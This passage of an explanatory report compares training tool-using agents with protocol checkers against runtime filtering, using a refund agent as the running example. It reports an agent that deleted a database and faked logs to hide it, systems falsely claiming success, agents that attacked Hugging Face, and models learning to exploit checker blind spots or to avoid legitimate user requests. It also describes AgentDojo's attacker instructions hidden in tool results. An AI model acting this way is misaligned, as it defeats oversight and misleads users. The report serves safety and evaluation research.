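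The two columns also seem to come from different test tasks. Before training, the shared starting model produced 0.63 self-correction phrases per trace in one column and 19.7 in the other. Isolating the judge's effect would require training on the same tasks twice, once with unit tests and once with the judge.

The shorter traces were not necessarily worse. Before training, the model often got stuck in loops of malformed tool calls. On one finance task, it used 113 turns and 55 tool calls, while the trained model solved the task better with 12 turns and 6 calls. Success on the finance tests rose from 17.3% to 22.4%. Fewer calls are a bad sign only if the protocol required the missing ones. Elkoussy and Perez's model also made far fewer calls after training, and its compliance rose.

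In the run with unit tests, the share of tool calls that returned an error rose from 31.6% to 35.8%, even as the agent solved more of the coding tasks. Some of these errors were probably ordinary failed commands rather than protocol breaches, but a developer should expect this pattern when the reward covers only the result. Later in the run, the agent spent so long reasoning that about 80% of attempts timed out, and the average reward fell from 0.51 to about 0.14. Raoof and colleagues used a version saved before this collapse.

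### Wrong verdicts as noise in the reward

Missed breaches are one of the two ways in which a checker can give the wrong reward. A false pass rewards an invalid output, and a false rejection withholds the reward from a valid one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat both as random noise. The true reward R* is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, and the checker reports R, which may differ:

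- ρ₀ is the probability that an invalid output passes. It equals one minus the checker's coverage.
- ρ₁ is the probability that the checker rejects a valid output.

The average reported reward is then:

average R = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × R* + ρ₀

If the checker catches 70% of invalid outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones, ρ₀ is 0.3 and ρ₁ is 0.1. Valid outputs then receive an average reward of 0.9, and invalid ones receive 0.3. The gap is 0.6, down from 1 with a perfect checker. Valid outputs receive more reward on average as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1.

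Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction solves the equation for the true reward:

corrected reward = (R − ρ₀) ÷ (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

In the example, the corrected reward is 1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail. Valid outputs then receive an average reward of 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and invalid ones receive 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as they should. If the checker is very unreliable, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rewards vary widely.

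The forward correction avoids the division and needs only ρ₁. It weights each update by ρ₁ after a pass and by ρ₁ − 1 after a fail, which are 0.1 and −0.9 here. Valid outputs have an average weight of 0 and invalid ones an average of −0.6, so training lowers the probability of invalid outputs.

To estimate ρ₁, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected outputs. If a program passes 600 of 1,000 outputs, and the model overturns 10 of 100 sampled rejections, about 40 of the 400 rejections were wrong. Assuming that all the passes were right, about 640 outputs were correct, so ρ₁ is 40 ÷ 640, or about 6%.

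Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected rewards directly into the update. They report that both corrections improved training on mathematics problems and that the forward version was more stable under heavy noise.

The forward weights are the reported reward minus a constant (0.9 in the example). Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the update. Under this noise model, the uncorrected reward therefore also moves the model in the right direction on average, though more weakly than an error-free reward would. The benefit of the forward correction presumably comes from steadier updates. These results assume that errors don't depend on what the output contains.

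### Why random errors average out and systematic ones don't

The refund checker violates that assumption because it catches every premature refund and misses every improper promise. Suppose 80% of outputs are valid, 14% contain a premature refund and 6% contain an improper promise. The checker then passes 30% of invalid outputs, and they are always the ones that contain an improper promise.

For comparison, a second checker passes each invalid output with a random 30% chance. We assume that neither checker rejects valid outputs, and that training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Under the ideal trained model, the probability of each output is then its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β lets training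 change the model more.

| Strength of the drift penalty | Invalid rate with random errors | Invalid rate with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.02% | 7.0% |

With random errors, both kinds of breach earn 0.3 on average, less than the 1 point for a valid output, so more training keeps reducing them. Some individual updates are wrong, but correct ones outnumber them over many rollouts. With systematic errors, a premature refund earns nothing and an improper promise earns as much as a valid reply, so training eliminates the refunds but does not discourage the promises. The invalid rate settles at 7%, the rate a perfect filter with the same coverage would produce.

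A small reward advantage for the missed breach is enough to break that tie and cause displacement. If the reward also included customer satisfaction, and improper promises earned an extra 0.2 points for it, the invalid rate at β = 0.1 would rise to about 36%. The calculation leaves out carry-over because it treats each kind of output separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

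A program repeats its errors, because it gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same output. The effect of those errors on training depends on whether the model can learn to predict them. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model can easily learn to start every answer that way. False rejections can be just as predictable. Cai and colleagues also cite an analysis of mathematics training data in which over 38% of the responses that a program had marked wrong were correct. Answers in an unexpected format are a common cause of such errors. These errors may do less damage than false acceptances. For example, a refund agent whose checker accepts "40.00" but rejects "40" would soon learn to write "40.00", and the customer would get the same refund.

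### How many wrong verdicts training tolerates

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied the errors that real judges make. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to answer medical, legal and financial questions. A language-model judge scored each answer against a list of weighted criteria to supply the reward. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained models and served as the reference for each judge's accuracy. The study measured each judge's agreement with the reference by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct with the share of the reference's positive verdicts that the judge also gave.

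Judges that agreed more with the reference didn't reliably produce better models. On the full medical test, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with the expensive judge Grok 4.20 and 0.45 with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B. With GPT oss 20B, the model scored only 0.37, although that judge had a higher F1 than Grok. Averaged over all the tests, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best judge and captured 95% of the available improvement. On a sample of medical tasks, Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer can't assume it would do as well on a new task.

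This tolerance had limits. The smallest trained model finished well below its starting score when the judge was LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54 on the difficult medical questions. More surprisingly, the model trained with an untrained copy of itself as the judge also finished below its starting score, although that judge's F1 was about 0.76. Gemma 4 26B had the same F1 on these questions and was among the best judges for training.

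The number of errors therefore can't explain the difference between these two judges. Their errors may differ in kind, and a judge that fails to notice the same mistakes as the trained model seems especially likely to reward mistakes the model already tends to make. Plesner and colleagues didn't separate types of error, so this is a conjecture.

GRPO also makes some systematic errors harmless. If a judge wrongly rejects the same criterion in all eight rollouts for a prompt, every score drops by the same amount and the advantages don't change. A judge can therefore be consistently too strict, agree poorly with the reference and still rank the rollouts correctly. Errors do damage when they favour one rollout over another because of something the model can learn to produce.

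The study is weaker evidence about errors that every judge misses. The reference models are also language models, so they may share blind spots with the judges that supplied the rewards. If a trained model had learned to exploit a shared blind spot, its final grade would have gone up. Plesner and colleagues also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, but the answers a judge sees keep changing during training. A developer who tolerates wrong verdicts from a protocol checker during training would have to have people review the trained agent's outputs afterward.

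### Tasks that no agent could complete

A reward can be wrong even if the checker makes no mistakes, because the training environment may be broken. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 websites that language models had generated for training web agents. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, invalid data, and prices or names that differed between pages. An agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. In the rest, a required button might be missing, or no sequence of actions could produce the result the checker tested for.

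The checker correctly reports that such a task is unfinished, but the result counts as the agent's failure even though the website is at fault. An agent that could complete 80% of working tasks would complete only about 39% of all tasks here.

How an impossible task affects training depends on the reward. With GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, the task only wastes computation, because every rollout scores zero. Partial credit or a penalty for each step gives failed rollouts different scores, and training acts on those differences. A penalty for each step, for example, may teach the agent to give up early, because a short failure is penalized less than a long one.

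The danger to a protocol is greater when an agent can complete the task only by breaking the protocol. Suppose the identity tool on the refund agent's test system always returns an error. An agent that follows the rules can't issue any refunds, while one that skips the identity check can. A reward for completed refunds would then teach the agent to skip the check, unless the checker penalised the breach heavily enough.

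Zhang and colleagues repair the websites before training begins. Their system records each site's pages, links, data and tasks in a structured form. Programs check that the pages are reachable and the data is valid, while other verifiers look for contradictions and missing steps. The system then fixes the faults, starting with those that cause others, until it finds at least one working sequence of actions for every task. The share of tasks that an agent could complete rose to 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues also report that agents trained on the repaired sites performed better, including on established web benchmarks.

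Faults can also appear during training, like the renamed field that disrupted the scoring in *ToolRLA*. Raoof and colleagues exclude rollouts that fail because of temporary network or sandbox faults, but give zero reward to those that time out or can't be parsed. A developer training a refund agent could make a similar distinction by recording whether each failed call came from the agent's arguments or from the test system, and by regularly running a known valid trace through every practice task.

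## Training and filtering compared

The argument for training an agent with a checker, instead of only filtering its outputs, rests on four claims:

1. A filter teaches the model nothing, so the model keeps making the same errors.
2. A trained model follows the protocol by default.
3. Users therefore receive fewer invalid outputs from a trained model than from a filtered one.
4. The trained model also costs less to run, because it needs no checks or retries.

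Ball makes a similar argument in *CAPE*. He calls runtime guardrails necessary but insufficient, because a model learns nothing about the underlying requirements from being repeatedly blocked. But the third claim doesn't follow from the first two, which concern the unaided invalid rate, while the third concerns the delivered rate. An excellent filter may still catch the invalid outputs of a model that has learned nothing.

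### Learning from blocked calls

Filtering does not change the model's weights, so an agent may correct itself after an error message but still start the next conversation with the same tendencies. However, the developer can save the checker's verdicts and train on them later.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tried this with a program that normally blocks forbidden tool calls. Yu tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain an attacker's hidden instructions, such as an order to transfer money. Yu wrote a one-page policy for each of three areas (banking, travel and office work), which an earlier system compiled into rules. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted practice tasks, and Yu fine-tuned it on the traces that succeeded without breaking the rules. A second stage used DPO on 113 pairs of traces. In each pair, the preferred trace succeeded and followed the rules,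 and the rejected one ended right after a call that the program would have blocked. For comparison, Yu also used rejected traces from other kinds of failure.

The table shows how the models did on new tasks under attack, with the blocking program switched off:

| Training | Traces with a breach | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on all successful traces | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
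| Fine-tuning on successful traces without a breach | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then DPO against failures without a breach | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then DPO against failures of any kind | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then DPO against traces with a breach | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Using the program's verdicts only to select good examples made little difference, because most successful traces already followed the protocol. The large drop in invalid outputs came from training the model away from traces that the program rejected. A developer who already runs a filter can therefore collect useful training data by logging the outputs it blocks.

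### How far trained compliance goes

The second claim is only partly true. Yu's best model still broke a rule in 10.3% of traces. Yu counted breaches with the same program that supplied the training verdicts, so this figure excludes any breach the program can't detect. When Yu left one area's rules and tasks out of the training data, breaches there fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, so the improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar rules. Ball reports that models trained with CAPE comply 96.2% of the time without guardrails, although his main comparison gives averages of 97.5% and 94.4%.

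Training can also teach an agent to avoid actions that users want. Yu found 71 successful practice traces with a call that the program would have blocked, and in 26 of them the user had asked for the blocked action. A developer can fix an overly strict filter by editing a rule, but a model trained on that filter's verdicts may keep avoiding the action until the developer retrains it.

The average completion rates may hide a case of this. In one of Yu's training runs, the success rate on travel tasks that require changing a record fell from 64.3% to zero, while the rate for similar office tasks rose from 12.9% to 23.7%. The test set had only six travel tasks, so one or two of them may account for the drop. Even so, a developer should measure completed tasks separately for each kind of action before concluding that training did no harm.

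### CAPE's comparison with eight attempts

Ball tested the third claim directly. He had the untrained model generate eight answers to each prompt and took the first that passed every policy. This lowered the average violation rate from 35.1% to 4.5%. The CAPE-trained models, answering once, averaged 2.5% with the frontier parser and 5.6% with the open-weight parser.

Ball names the parser for the two trained models but not for the filter. If the filter used the frontier parser, training did better by 2.0 points, the 44% reduction Ball reports. If it used the open-weight parser, filtering did better by 1.1 points. Both differences are larger than the variation between CAPE's training runs, but Ball gives no such variation for the filter. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method delivers fewer invalid outputs.

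The filter's 4.5% also needs an explanation. If the eight attempts were independent and every prompt equally difficult, all eight would fail for only about 0.02% of prompts. There are two likely reasons for the gap:

- The filter accepted some invalid answers. A checker that flags 91% of invalid answers would leave a delivered rate of 4.5% even if every prompt eventually produced an answer that passed.
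- Some prompts defeated the model almost every time, so none of the eight answers passed.

In the first case, a better parser would improve both the filter and the training data. The second case would favour CAPE's correction step, which helps most on such prompts. Ball doesn't report how many prompts had no passing answer, a figure that would help to distinguish the two cases.

Zhang estimates that running the filter takes eight times as much compute as generating a single answer. This assumes that the system always generates eight answers, but a system that needs only one passing answer can stop at the first. With a failure rate of 35.1% and independent failures, it would need 1.5 attempts on average. If difficult prompts account for the whole 4.5%, the average rises to about 2.0 under the beta distribution that Zhang used for retries. Generating all eight answers at once would reduce waiting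 time but use the full eight times as much compute.

### When training pays for itself

Whether training is cheaper depends on how many requests the agent will handle. Let T be the cost of training, g the cost of generating one output, v the cost of checking it, and q the share of outputs that fail the check. If failures are independent, retrying until an output passes costs (g + v) ÷ (1 − q) per request. If the trained agent runs without a filter, each request costs only g. Training then pays for itself after N requests:

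N = T ÷ [(g + v) ÷ (1 − q) − g]

If the developer keeps the filter after training, and the trained agent's failure rate is r, the saving comes only from fewer retries:

N = T ÷ [(g + v) × (1 ÷ (1 − q) − 1 ÷ (1 − r))]

Ball estimates the computing cost of training at $8,000 to $12,000 and the cost of parsing an answer with a frontier model at $0.02 to $0.04. Writing the policies costs another $2,000 to $4,000, but both methods need them. The table assumes that training costs $10,000, that generating an output costs one cent, and that 2.5% of the trained agent's outputs fail the check:

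| Failure rate before training | Cost of one check | Break-even if the filter goes | Break-even if the filter stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $0.03 | 194,000 requests | 488,000 requests |
| 35% | practically zero | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 5% | $0.03 | 311,000 | 9.3 million |
| 5% | practically zero | 19 million | 37 million |

Training makes up for the compute it uses soonest when the agent often fails and each check takes a lot of compute. If the agent rarely fails and each check takes little compute, this would take tens of millions of requests. A check that runs a short program uses almost no compute. OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models, which uses classifiers and automated investigators, adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

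These formulas leave out the cost of the breaches themselves. In the first row, removing the filter saves about $5.15 per 100 requests. If the trained agent delivers 5.6% invalid outputs and the filtered one 4.5%, as in one reading of Ball's results, removing the filter also lets through 1.1 more breaches per 100 requests. Removing it therefore loses money if a breach costs more than about $4.70, as a wrong refund usually would. In the other reading, the trained agent delivers only 2.5% invalid outputs, so training leads to fewer breaches and also saves money once the developer has recovered its initial cost.

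### Circumstances that favour one method

When an action can't be undone, the system has to check the call before it runs. This check can also help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that such checks raised success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the records, because they blocked changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

Blocking and filtering cannot make the agent close a ticket it has left open. Training is better suited to such omissions, because a verdict at the end of a practice conversation can change what the agent does in the middle of the next one. Another option is the predictive monitor of Alamdari and colleagues. It samples possible continuations and, when the risk of a breach is high, takes the next action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. The monitor reduced violations even though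 the original agents had received the same rules at every step, but the extra sampling requires more computation while the agent runs.

Training has three disadvantages of its own. First, rules change, and Ball warns that policies can fall behind a company's actual requirements. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a developer can update a filter the same day, but an agent trained on the old period will keep proposing late refunds until someone retrains it.

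Many developers also use closed models whose weights they can't change. They can put the policy in the prompt, which *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) finds reduces violations but still leaves substantial errors. Its alternative is to train a separate guard model on examples of tool calls, each paired with a policy and a label for whether the call complies. The developer can then improve enforcement without changing the agent.

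Finally, training can't guarantee compliance. A trained agent that commits no breaches in 1,000 representative test conversations could still have a true breach rate as high as 0.3%, or 300 breaches in 100,000 conversations. A program that checks every call against the identity rule will block every violation of that rule, as long as the program and the records it reads are correct.

### The case for a runtime contract

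*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around an agent should enforce safety while the agent runs. Under the proposed contract, the software blocks dangerous actions in advance and accepts a task as complete only if there is evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It would rerun the tests to confirm a repair to a program, for example, or find the payment in the shop's records to confirm a refund.

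The argument for filtering is strongest when people are trying to make the agent fail. A low average invalid rate is little protection against a customer who finds wording that triggers a breach and keeps using it. Ng and colleagues cite research showing that training examples can't cover every input and that, for any behaviour, some prompt can bring it out in a trained model. A list of permitted tools works the same way however persuasive the customer is. Training did help Yu's model against an unfamiliar attack template, reducing breaches from 37.7% to 11.0%, but a fixed template is easier to resist than an attacker who keeps adapting.

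Ng and colleagues also describe failures that simple checks could have caught. A coding agent deleted a database while changes were forbidden, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had invented. A search for the citations would have exposed them.

They support the position with four surveys:

- Of 52 incidents between 2016 and January 2026, they judged that working runtime controls could have fully prevented 40 and partly contained 11. They attributed only one mainly to the system's internal goals.
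- In 32 cases, one of them disputed, a system reported success although its work was broken, incomplete, invented or harmful. For each case they identified a check that would have exposed the false report, such as a citation search or a test run.
- Of 12 agent systems, 11 recorded tool outputs, but only two documented a requirement for evidence before accepting a task as complete. One of those two was a benchmark.
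- Among the titles of 28,560 conference papers, work on training outnumbered work on runtime controls by roughly 8 to 12 times.

The surveys provide stronger evidence that runtime checks would be useful than that training is inferior. Ng and colleagues judged whether runtime controls could have stopped each incident, but not whether better training could have. Incidents that training prevented never appeared in their list. Their judgement also assumes that someone had written the relevant rule and that it worked. The count of papers measures how much attention each approach receives, not how well it works.

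Training on a program's verdicts uses the same formal rule as blocking does, so one of the central criticisms of conventional training doesn't apply to it. Ng and colleagues object that conventional training optimises a learned estimate of human preferences, which a model can exploit without anyone noticing, whereas breaches of a formal rule are visible and quick to fix. But with both training on verdicts and blocking, a breach is visible only if the checker detects it.

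The paper answers several objections to runtime control. One is that a sufficiently capable agent might get around external limits, so developers should concentrate on its goals. Ng and colleagues reply that such an agent could also deceive its evaluators, so relying on training alone is unsafe. Recent experience supports both arguments. After its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

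Another objection is that the approach takes too much work. Ng and colleagues answer that most systems already keep logs and run tests, and that defining the evidence for each kind of task is a one-time job. That seems optimistic for a refund desk, where each new policy may change what counts as evidence. Their answer about creative work is stronger. The contract applies to an action's effects, so an agent could draft a letter freely but would need an approved recipient and attachments before sending it.

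### Using training and filtering together

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes an early product feature that combines training and filtering to make a model's output match a schema supplied by the developer. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, an older version of GPT-4 succeeded less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o, a newer model trained to understand complicated schemas, succeeded 93% of the time. Masking invalid tokens as GPT-4o generated its output raised the score to 100%.

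Training and other improvements in the newer model removed most of the failures, and the mask removed the last seven percentage points. OpenAI gave no score for the older model with the mask, so we can't tell from its figures how many failures the mask alone would have removed. But a mask works better on a model that already tends to write valid outputs, because it forces an unlikely continuation less often.

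The 100% figure covers only the format. OpenAI warned that values in a correctly formatted output could still be wrong, and that refusals and outputs cut off by a length limit would not match the schema. The first request with a new schema also took longer, typically up to ten seconds, while the system prepared the mask.

Training with a checker leaves fewer breaches to be caught by a filter that uses the same checker, but it does not eliminate them. In one of Yu's runs, the checking program intervened in 39.2% of traces before training and 8.8% afterwards, so keeping it after training still prevented many breaches.

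Suppose that after training, 1% of the refund agent's outputs contain a detectable breach and 7% contain an undetectable one. Filtering with the same checker lowers the delivered invalid rate from 8% to 7.1%. Adding a second checker that flags half of the remaining breaches would lower it to 3.7%, assuming no false rejections.

A second checker is useful to the extent that it catches breaches the first one misses. Even a checker that detects 90% of all breaches adds nothing if the first checker misses the same 10%. A checker with access to different information is more likely to help.

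*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) is about breaches that depend on facts the agent can't see. Suppose the shop's finance department has frozen an account, but the freeze appears only in a record that the agent never reads. A permitted refund and a forbidden one look identical to the agent, so training can't teach it to tell them apart. It could learn to look up the record if it had a suitable tool, or to refuse both refunds.

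Wu and Gong's checker has access to this kind of information and simulates how an action would affect the organisation's data. It substantially outperformed a checker that inspected only the content of the agent's outputs, although Wu and Gong describe the test conditions as favourable. They reviewed all 600 traces from five models by hand to obtain reliable labels, and changed 5.3% of the original ones.

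A second checker gradually loses its value if the developer trains on its verdicts too, so the developer has to keep some information out of the reward.

OpenAI has proposed a similar separation for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines combine three safeguards:

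- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in a task, and should penalise attempts to do so.
- Containment should keep models inside secure test environments, which developers repeatedly attack with the models in training to find weaknesses.
- Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen and be able to pause a run automatically.

The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that supply rewards. If the graders saw it, the model might learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, and monitors that read the same reasoning would become less reliable.

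These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In its later statement, OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. As a model gains wider access, it says, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important.
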